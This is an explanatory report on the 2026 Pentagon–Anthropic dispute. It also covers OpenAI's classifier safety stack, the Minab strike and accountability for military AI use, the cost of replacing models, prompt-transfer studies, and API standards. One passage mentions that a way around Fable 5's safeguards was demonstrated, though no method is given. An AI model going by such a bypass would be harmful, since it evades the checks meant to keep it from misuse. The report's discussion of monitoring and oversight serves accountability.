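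The courts disagree about why the government acted. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but it rejected the free speech claim she had accepted. Lin was more suspicious of the government's motives because she gave weight to Michael's friendly email and the public insults that came with the directives. The appeals court was also wary of interfering in a war. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the litigation, quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict".

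Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labeled a national security threat. If a vendor risks that label for openly refusing a use, the next vendor has a strong reason not to ask how the Pentagon is using its model.

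On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

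### OpenAI kept more of the machinery

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions about people. It said the models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI would operate itself. The stack included classifiers that OpenAI could run and update to check whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits. OpenAI staff with security clearances would also be involved.

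OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon was worded more loosely than Anthropic's. It let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes and tied most of the limits to existing law and policy. OpenAI published only excerpts, so outsiders can't tell what happens if its classifiers block something the Pentagon considers lawful.

The two companies therefore protected similar limits in nearly opposite ways. Anthropic wrote two prohibitions into its contract but had no way to check compliance, while OpenAI allowed broader use but said it would keep running software that might detect or block a forbidden request. If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI has more technical influence over the Pentagon's daily use of AI than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, even though the Pentagon said it was removing Anthropic to prevent a vendor from interfering.

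One possible explanation is that the Pentagon minded the refusal more than the access, which would fit Judge Lin's view of the case and, in part, the appeals court's. Another is that it expected OpenAI's safeguards to make little difference. Amodei took the second view in an internal memo published by the news site The Information, and Lin quoted his description of OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the business, so his opinion isn't strong evidence. The public can't settle the question because it can't see whether, or how often, OpenAI's classifiers intervene on the Pentagon's systems.

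OpenAI's arrangement adds a classifier that the vendor can update, so another part of the system may change without the deployer's consent. The classifier could also block a legitimate request at a bad moment, as happened at the CDC. But with this arrangement, somebody outside the chain of command might notice misuse, a benefit that Claude Gov lacked.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still using Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

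The cause is in dispute. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision. His lack of knowledge fits the court record. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores, so it would know only what the Pentagon or a contractor chose to tell it.

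Nothing public shows that Claude contributed to the deaths. An old map or database could have produced the same mistake without any language model. If Claude was involved, it might have summarised a report correctly, repeated an error in it or added a new one, and each would call for a different remedy. To find out what happened, an investigator would need the prompts, the answers, the documents behind them and a record of what the officers did next. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could have the prompts and answers, and a gateway's log wouldn't contain the officers' later actions.

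### Control inside the department and accountability outside it

This arrangement gave the Pentagon fairly good internal oversight. It could examine its own use of Claude, test each version and stop the model when it wanted. There is also a good democratic argument for leaving those powers with the government, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

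That argument depends on voters and Congress being able to find out what the government did, and the record here is poor. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no milder measures. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who was outside the contract talks. Judge Lin found that Michael had written the assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic.

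The public learned most of what it knows about Claude Gov's safeguards because Anthropic had the money and the motive to sue. The risk scores, the testing arrangements and the limits of the usage policy would probably have stayed private without the lawsuits. A company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms would have had no reason to disclose such details. The logs are secret too, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records.

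One response is to give vendors a better view of how their models are used, as OpenAI's agreement may partly do. A vendor can recognise a pattern of misuse that officials would prefer to ignore. But it also wants to keep its customer, and a company with several billion dollars at stake is not an impartial inspector. Its cleared employees also can't publish what they see. Even a vendor with full access to the Maven prompts might have told the public nothing about Minab.

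An inspector general (an official who investigates a department from within and also reports to Congress) or a congressional committee would be a better choice, because both can demand classified records and neither sells AI. They would need the Pentagon to keep the records until they asked for them. If the Pentagon deleted raw prompts after 30 days, as GSA does on USAi, investigators who began an inquiry in June could no longer read what officers had asked Claude in the first weeks of the war.

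## What it takes to replace a model

The Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it wanted, but its staff and contractors had spent about a year building things that relied on it. An institution that changes models can use the gateway to redirect requests quickly, but it also has to move or rebuild everything that relied on the old model, which takes most of the effort.

### What survives the change

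| What the institution has built | What it keeps | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| API calls | Ordinary requests, if the gateway translates them | Calls to features that only the old vendor offers |
| Prompts | The text | Checking that the text still has the same effect |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and formats | Testing how the new model uses each tool |
| Agents | The program around the model | Testing whole tasks from start to finish |
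| Fine-tuning | The training examples | The training |
| Search index | All of it, if the program that built it stays | Every document, if that program goes too |
| Tests | Questions and expected answers | Grading rules that assumed the old model's style |
| Security approval | Some of the evidence | Review of the new model and its host |
| Staff habits | General skill with AI | Knowledge of the model's typical mistakes |

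Ordinary API calls transfer best to another vendor's model, but features that only one vendor offers cause problems. For example, models from OpenAI or Google can't use the encrypted reasoning that Claude returns, so an agent loses that reasoning if the gateway changes vendors in the middle of a task.

A tool definition describes what a tool does and lists the inputs the model must supply. A tool that searches case files, for example, might need a case number and a date. Any current model can read the definition, but a replacement may search too often or too rarely, or write the date in a format the database rejects. Switching vendors also means losing any tools that ran on the old vendor's servers.

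Agents magnify such differences because they take many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of tasks, while one that does so 97% of the time finishes only about 54%. A two-point drop per step would be hard to notice in a test of single questions, but staff would notice nearly half of their tasks failing.

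Fine-tuning means training a model further on an institution's own examples, such as letters that its lawyers have approved. This adjusts the weights of one model, and the institution can't simply copy the adjustment to another. To fine-tune a replacement, it can reuse the examples if it saved them, but it has to find a vendor that offers fine-tuning and pay for the training again. A newer model with a good prompt may do just as well without fine-tuning, so it's worth testing that first.

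Many institutions also let a model search their documents. A separate program, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages about similar subjects get similar numbers. The institution can replace the model that writes the answers and keep these numbers. If it has to replace the embedding model, it must process every document again, because the numbers from two embedding models aren't comparable. The computing is usually cheap. Two million passages of 500 tokens each come to a billion tokens, which would cost $100 at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens. But the searches will then return somewhat different passages, and somebody has to check those too.

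The tests are the most useful thing to carry over, since they show what else has broken. But a test that looks for a particular phrase will fail a good answer that words the point differently. If the old model graded the answers, the institution also needs a new grader, which may mark more strictly or more leniently.

People's habits are the hardest part of replacing a model to see. Staff who have used a model for months know which of its answers need a second look. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones. She studies automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, and expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition. The heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate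 workflows, would be the most exposed.

### How well prompts carry over

Researchers usually test whether a prompt transfers between models by tuning it for one model and running it unchanged on another. Comparing the result with that of a plain prompt shows whether the borrowed prompt helps, and comparing it with that of a prompt tuned for the second model shows how much performance the institution loses by not retuning. Suppose the new model scores 70% with a plain prompt, 80% with its own tuned prompt and 76% with the borrowed one. The borrowed prompt helps, but it provides only six of the ten percentage points that retuning would add, or 60% of the possible gain.

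Prompts tuned for one model have mixed results on others when compared with a plain prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned system prompts for 11 models and tried each on the other ten, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Most transfers made no difference or lowered accuracy, and the average change in accuracy was −1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found better results when it ran the best prompt from each of seven models on seven others, using the same chess puzzles throughout. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

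The chess results also show that a prompt's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on others. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 improved all seven. One explanation is that heavy tuning can fit a prompt to a single model's quirks, though a few prompts for chess puzzles are weak evidence for a general rule.

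An older experiment, *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), falls somewhere in between. Prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually still beat the untuned prompt on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, though generally by less than on DeepSeek. In a few cases they did worse than the untuned prompt.

Some prompts transfer very well, even by the stricter standard of comparison with a prompt tuned for the new model. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for system prompts that make creative writing more varied and original. On three models, prompts made for other models achieved between 84% and 112% of the gains from prompts made for those three, so some transferred prompts did better. On a fourth, much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, prompts from two other models achieved only about two thirds of the gain in variety.

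How well a prompt transfers also depends on the model it was written for. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts to the minimum that each of six models needed, then tried the shortened prompts on the other five. Prompts shortened for Gemma 2 9B averaged 96.7% accuracy, and those for Mistral Small 24B averaged 88.8%. Only these two models' prompts worked on all the others.

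*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) sums up earlier research more pessimistically. When several models rank the same prompts from best to worst, they agree only weakly, at 0.238 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The best templates did not transfer even between models of the same family.

These results conflict less than they appear to. An institution that wants the best possible prompt for a new model has to start again, but an old prompt will often work tolerably well, which is enough for most offices. Even when the average change is close to zero, however, many cases can get worse, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. In the chess experiment, a third did. Most of the experiments also used prompts that software had tuned for puzzles and exam questions. Prompts that civil servants wrote by hand may transfer better, because they are less closely fitted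 to one model, or worse, because they specify formats and exceptions that models treat differently.

Moving an agent to a new model involves more than moving its prompt, and few studies have measured the effects so far. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents complied with their instructions after coming under pressure, and then replaced the underlying model. Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%, so the largest shift was 3.3 points, between Gemma and GLM. Reloading the same model made no significant difference, so the shift came from the change of model.

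Gemma failed to comply 2.9% of the time and GLM 6.2%, so an institution that moved its agents from Gemma to GLM would see more than twice as many failures. Agents that moved to Gemma stayed closer to their old model's behaviour, while those that moved to GLM behaved much like any other GLM agent. An agent can therefore behave differently on a new model even if its owner copies its files exactly.

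A gateway can also change models in the middle of a conversation, and the new model then has to continue from answers it didn't write. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the second model sometimes stayed consistent with the first one's answers instead of going back to the source text. Scores on questions about a passage fell by about 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, when DeepSeek-v3.2 took over from GPT-5-nano. They rose by about the same amount when GPT-5-nano took over from Gemini 3, probably because the stronger model had given it good answers. Switching between versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference. When the owner has a choice, it's safer to change models between conversations, or to switch only to a model from the same vendor during a conversation.

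### An illustrative repair bill

Suppose an institution has 120 workflows, meaning regular uses of a model such as summarising complaints or drafting a standard letter. After the swap 15% of them fail, and each takes one person three days to repair:

120 × 0.15 × 3 = 54 days of repair

Both the failure rate and the repair time are invented, and the total time changes in proportion to each. It would be 18 days at a 5% failure rate and 108 days at 30%.

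The institution also has to find out which 18 workflows have failed. Checking all 120 by hand, at half a day each, adds 60 days of work, more than the repairs take. Three people would need 38 working days for the whole job, or nearly eight weeks. If the institution already has automatic tests that cut the checking to a twentieth of a day per workflow, the checking takes six days of work and the same three people finish the whole job in four weeks.

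Using the gateway to point 120 workflows at a new model takes so little time that it is left out of the total. The gateway can also help staff check the new model by sending copies of real requests to both models for a few weeks, so that staff can compare the answers. This only works if the old model is still running and the new one is approved to receive the requests. The gateway doesn't repair prompts or shorten a security review.

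A review could easily take longer than everything else. If approval takes six months, the institution waits six months whether the repairs take four weeks or eight. It can avoid this wait by having a second vendor approved in advance, but it also needs to test that vendor's model on its own work. It then has to keep testing both models as vendors release new versions, and pay for work that may never be needed.

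### The Pentagon removes Claude

The Pentagon had no backup on its classified networks, where Claude was until recently the only authorised model. In an interview reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled telling Hegseth that the department depended on one software provider "without another alternative", and acknowledged that Claude had become "deeply embedded". He said he needed "redundancy", so he wanted several vendors on identical terms.

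Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that when President Trump issued his order on February 27, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider. That put the deadline in late August.

About a week after the order, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside secure military networks, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". In the same article, Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took months. Both accounts can be true, because the source was describing the technical step of installation, while Kahn was mostly describing the permissions and work around it.

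By March 17 the Pentagon had barely begun replacing the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month to start moving away from them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

In a Reuters report that month, carried by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. An official said in the same report that staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for some tasks Claude used to handle, including searches of large datasets. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift data. Two people familiar with Palantir's Maven system said it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one said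 Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

Some staff also delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. This was a reasonable gamble, because anyone who moved quickly risked rebuilding everything for a new model and then having to move it all back.

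Smaller companies reacted faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor whose firm backed ten start-ups with Pentagon business. Within days, all ten had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun replacing it. They probably had less to move, and they couldn't afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The investor's account gives no date for completing the switch.

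On September 10, about two weeks after the deadline, Michael said that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quoted him as saying that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". On October 5, 220 days after the order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, reported that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was in so many systems.

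Michael said in September that Claude had been removed from Maven "months ago", but the BBC's sources said it was still there the week before the BBC's report. Michael had an interest in presenting the removal as a success, and the sources may have known only part of the system. Both accounts could also be true if Palantir had moved the main tasks off Claude by the summer and left it installed for a few others. The date of Maven's last request to Claude would settle the matter. The Pentagon or Palantir should have it in their logs, but neither has published it.

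It is not even entirely clear that the military has stopped using Anthropic's models. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, October 26, 2026) says it was far from certain that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic. However, the reports it links to for the continuing difficulty date from March, so they add little to what the BBC found in October. A better reason for doubt is that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the rest of the department was removing Claude.

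The Pentagon finished much sooner than Saunders's 12 to 18 months, which referred to formal certification of a replaced system. A department whose leaders badly want a result can have its review prioritized. It may also have replaced the model inside existing systems without certifying each system from scratch. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers did the same checks faster or did fewer of them. If they did fewer, they would have saved some of that time by compromising safety.

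No one published a measure of how well the work went before and after the replacement, either. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These opinions are about different releases at different times, so a comparison of ChatGPT in September with Claude in February reflects six months of general progress as well as differences between the vendors.

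Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which had no API access, no way to build agents and no connection to email. Someone using Claude with the same limits might have been just as slow.

The Pentagon could have collected better evidence with little effort. It had six months while Claude was still running, long enough to give Claude and the new models the same few hundred tasks and have officers grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Without such a comparison, the 90% figure measures only how much work had moved off Claude. That work may include tasks the new models do better, tasks they do worse, and perhaps some that people now do themselves in tools such as Excel.

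### Civilian agencies with other models to hand

GSA could drop Claude from USAi on the day of Trump's order because the platform already had models from other vendors on the same page, behind the same login. GSA didn't have to install or approve a new model, and an employee who wanted a summary could choose another model from the menu.

Multi-model software explains only part of the contrast with the Pentagon's seven months. The GSA employees who used USAi for summaries and drafts had little to rebuild, while Maven's users had workflows that other software depended on. GSA also already had permission to use the alternatives. A gateway with several approved vendors behind it lets an agency change models quickly when the work is simple, but these two cases aren't enough to determine how quickly Maven could have changed models with one.

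Shutting a model off quickly is only part of replacing it. Agencies have not published how many employees moved to which model, how many prompts they had to rewrite, or how many people gave up on the task. A ban that takes effect the same day also gives agencies no time to test the replacement beforehand.

GSA also cancelled a contract through which many other agencies could get Claude, according to Anthropic's complaint, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). After a court blocked the ban, Claude gradually returned. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it through a reseller in May and again in July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The top IT official at the Energy Department, which first bought Claude in 2024, said that "everybody wants" it.

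By September the government-wide deal was in force again at $1 per user, and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that it would run until October 31. GSA announced a new agreement on October 27. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a 40% discount on usage-based charges, with no minimum purchase. GSA's documentation for USAi also covers Anthropic's models, which suggests that they are back on the platform.

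The injunction made it legal to use Claude again, but each agency still had to decide whether to buy it and what to move back. An agency that had spent the spring adapting prompts to another vendor's model would have to retest everything to return. It would also pay for every token instead of $1 per user, which makes long prompts and busy AI agents more expensive. The Pentagon has not had this choice because an appeals court upheld its own ban in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

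### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Trade articles that advise companies to keep several vendors often mention a 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models. They usually mean a June 12 government order, separate from the Pentagon dispute, that required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department issued the order under export-control rules, according to Fortune (2026).

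Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company had to disable both affected models for every customer to comply. Anthropic's other models kept working. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and thought this a poor reason to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

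At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government over losing access to a model, on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and it employed developers who were Canadian nationals working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint that it had lost the tool at the centre of its development "instantaneously". Legion called the harm "existential", arguing that AI was advancing so fast that the company could never regain lost ground, as The Next Web (2026) also reported. Legion was seeking a court order, so it had an incentive to describe the damage in the strongest terms.

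A gateway could have helped Legion by sending the developers' requests to an older Claude model or another vendor within minutes, and their work could presumably have continued. But Legion's complaint was about losing the most capable tool available to it, and a gateway can't supply a model that the government has withdrawn.

Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, gives the most detailed account of a gateway that worked. Its post *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026) says that Cosmic automatically moved every customer's agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 without downtime. Customers didn't have to change anything, and Opus 4.8 cost them less. The post gives no figures comparing the agents' work on the older model with their work on Fable 5. It also says that agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after July 1 unless a customer moved them back by hand, so a customer who missed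 the announcement may have kept the substitute for months without choosing it.

TrueFoundry, a gateway company, claims in an article promoting its own product that teams with automatic fallback stayed online while those tied to one provider did not. It gives no count of either group. The claim is plausible for requests that any competent model could handle, but it doesn't cover the quality of the answers, and nobody has published a customer survey that would test it.

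A company that rents a gateway can also lose access to a model because of the gateway's vendor. LLM Gateway, which resells access to many models, told customers in an undated notice, *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, that it had withdrawn Fable 5 while it dealt with "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic. The withdrawal may have been unrelated to the June order. LLM Gateway's automatic routing skipped the model, but applications that had requested Fable 5 by name got an error and had to change their own settings. These customers lost the model despite having a gateway, because they had pinned one version and someone else ran the gateway. The owner of a gateway therefore needs to name a tested substitute for every pinned model.

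Businesses drew a broader lesson from the affair, which Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank stated in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026): "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios that the episode favoured open models, because nobody could know whether the government would cut off access to future American ones. In September, *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reported a similar warning from Michael Pelosi of Cohere, who said only the customer should have the off switch. Cohere competes with Anthropic and sells models to companies with this worry, but what Pelosi warned about had plainly happened in June.

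The choice of substitute matters more than the advice to diversify suggests. Cosmic switched its agents to another model from the same vendor. This probably required few prompt changes, and it worked because the June order covered only two of Anthropic's models. It would have failed on USAi in February, when every Claude model became unavailable at once. A substitute from a different vendor protects against both events but is more likely to break prompts and agents. An owner that can afford the testing should keep one of each and switch to the same vendor's model first.

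## What open standards make interchangeable

A substitute model can fail because its vendor expects requests in a different format, or because it gives worse answers to requests it can process. Open standards address the first problem. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement, maintained through a process no single supplier controls. OpenAI argues that open standards make AI agents safer, easier to build and "more portable across tools and platforms". They do make it easier to move software built around one model to another, but the new model may still behave differently.

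### How a shared format saves work

Software written for one vendor's API often needs extensive changes before it works with another's (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). If an institution wants 30 applications to work with four vendors each, it may need 30 × 4 = 120 pieces of translation code. If everyone uses one format, each application and each vendor needs to support it only once, for a total of 30 + 4 = 34 implementations.

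A gateway already provides most of this saving by translating requests. A standard also makes the gateway itself replaceable. If the 30 applications use a standard format, the institution can switch gateways by changing little more than an address and a key, instead of rewriting every application to leave a company whose format no other gateway company supports.

The saving is a smaller share of the total once the time spent checking the model's work is included. In the earlier illustration, replacing the model behind 120 workflows took 54 days of repairs and 60 days of checking by hand. If a third of the failures came from differences in format, a perfect standard would save 18 of the 114 days. Staff would still have to check every workflow and repair those where the new model did the work badly.

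### One tool call in two formats

Suppose an employee asks about case 4471, and the application offers the model a tool named `find_case`. The table follows OpenAI's documentation for its newer Responses API and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The application describes the tool's inputs | `parameters` | `input_schema` |
| The model requests the tool | `"type": "function_call"` | `"type": "tool_use"` |
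| Label for matching the result to the call | `call_id` | `id` |
| The details | `"arguments": "{\"case\": \"4471\"}"` | `"input": {"case": "4471"}` |
| The application returns the result | `function_call_output` | `tool_result`, inside a user message |
| The tool fails | The developer describes the failure in the result | The developer can also set `is_error` to true |

A gateway can translate most of this mechanically. It renames the fields and converts OpenAI's tool-call arguments from a text string into the structured object that Anthropic uses. Anthropic's error flag has no counterpart in OpenAI's format, so the gateway must put the failure in the text of the result and rely on the model to detect it.

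The settings around the call are harder to carry across. OpenAI offers a "strict" mode that makes the details of a tool call follow the developer's specification. Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's older format, mainly so that developers can test Claude, but it ignores strict mode, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page. If the case database accepts dates only in a certain format, the application loses its guarantee that the model will supply them that way. For these requests, Anthropic also leaves out the summary of Claude's reasoning that its own format can return, and it moves instructions added midway through a conversation to the beginning.

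Anthropic silently ignores most of the fields it doesn't support, including the user's identifier and the setting for how much reasoning the model should do. The application keeps running without an error, so the institution may discover a dropped setting only through worse answers.

Commercial gateways lose information too. Databricks, a data-software company, translates a common format into several vendors' formats, and its *Query a model with the Open Responses API* lists the exceptions. Google's Gemini attaches an encrypted value to each tool call and requires it back with the result. Some agent software drops this value when it rebuilds the call from its name, label and details, so the next request fails.

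Anthropic's format can let a developer set a token budget for reasoning, while OpenAI's has a few levels of effort. LiteLLM's gateway has to convert the budget into a level when it translates from the first format to the second. In LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping*, every budget of 10,000 tokens or more becomes "high". An application that asks for 10,000 tokens on simple cases and 50,000 on difficult ones would therefore get the same setting for both.

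Some differences come from the models themselves, so better translation can't remove them. For example, an agency might want to force the model to search the case database before it answers, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 don't support forced tool calls, and Anthropic returns an error. FutureSearch's *LLM API Differences That Break Your Code* draws on a system that makes tens of thousands of calls a day to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The company found that the three APIs look increasingly alike but still differ in which requests they accept.

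### What a specification can require

The *Specification* of Open Responses, a format based on OpenAI's Responses API, covers field names and also sets rules for the server that receives a request. For instance, an application can describe two tools to the model, one that reads sales reports and one that sends email, and allow only the first. If the model calls the email tool anyway, the server must reject or suppress the call. The institution gets the same protection from every server that follows the rule, whichever model is running.

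Rules of this kind cannot ensure that a model selects the right report or summarises it correctly. Jones, in *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*, points out that a vendor can adopt the format without changing or retraining its model. This makes the standard easy to adopt, but it also means that two fully compliant models can give opposite answers to the same question.

The specification also lets vendors decide much of what they return. It has fields for a model's full reasoning, an encrypted copy and a summary, but all three are optional. Vendors can add their own features, marked with the company's name, and developers should not assume that these work anywhere else. A server that supports everything in the specification is compliant no matter how many extras it adds. An application that relies on those extras can therefore be locked in to one vendor even though it uses a compliant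 API.

### Who controls each interface

| Interface | What it connects | Who decides on changes | Open standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses APIs | Applications and models | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's Messages API | Applications and models | Anthropic | No |
| Open Responses | Applications and models | A steering committee under the Linux Foundation | Yes, formally, since October 2026 |
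| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | AI applications and outside tools or data | A project under the Linux Foundation | Yes, since December 2025 |
| Agent2Agent | Agents and other agents | A project under the Linux Foundation | Yes |

Many companies have copied OpenAI's formats, making them de facto standards. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open Responses* that he had hoped a formal standard would build on the older one, Chat Completions, because so many products had cloned it. But OpenAI can still change or abandon its formats. It shut down another interface, the Assistants API, on August 26, 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. In *Migrate to the Responses API*, OpenAI promises to keep supporting Chat Completions but recommends the newer Responses API for all new projects. GPT-6 Astra already requires the Responses API for tool calls, so an agent built on Chat Completions can't use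 tools with that model until someone adapts it.

OpenAI released Open Responses in January 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the web company Vercel were early supporters, according to InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* pointed out that success would favour OpenAI, because competitors would have to adapt to its design. Customers could switch more easily both to and from OpenAI.

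In October OpenAI gave Open Responses to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after many of the internet's shared software projects. The project's *Technical Charter* (2026) gives each steering committee member one vote, publishes the code under an open licence and forbids excluding participants because they compete with each other. These rules meet the definition of an open standard. However, the first voting members are the project's existing maintainers, who also vote on new members, and the charter doesn't limit how many voting members may work for one company. The committee's independence from OpenAI would be easier to judge after it had refused something OpenAI wanted.

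MCP covers a different connection, the one between AI applications and outside tools. An agency can write one MCP server for its case database, and any AI application that supports the protocol can then find and use the database's tools. The agency can keep that server when it changes models. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The project reported 10,000 active servers and support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as well as Claude (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange tasks and results. Both protocols are among the foundation's ten projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

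The foundation describes itself as neutral, but its largest funders sell AI or the computing it runs on. The Stack reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS, each paid $350,000 for influence over its direction, budget and choice of new projects. MCP's lead maintainer still works for Anthropic. The funders' influence is less of a concern for Open Responses, because its charter leaves technical decisions to the steering committee. Competitors also watch each other closely. But the agencies that will depend on these formats have no reserved seat, so they would have to send engineers to do the work to get a say.

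Government bodies have mostly left these formats to industry. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents that encourages industry-led standards and open protocols. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, covering areas such as risk management, quality management and record-keeping. These will affect what vendors must document and test, but they don't prescribe a format for requests to a model.

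*Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes OpenAI's Responses API as a de facto standard and proposes extensions for routing requests among several vendors. The IETF publishes many of the internet's core standards, but anyone can submit a draft, and publication of a draft doesn't mean the IETF endorses it.

### Massachusetts and the document format

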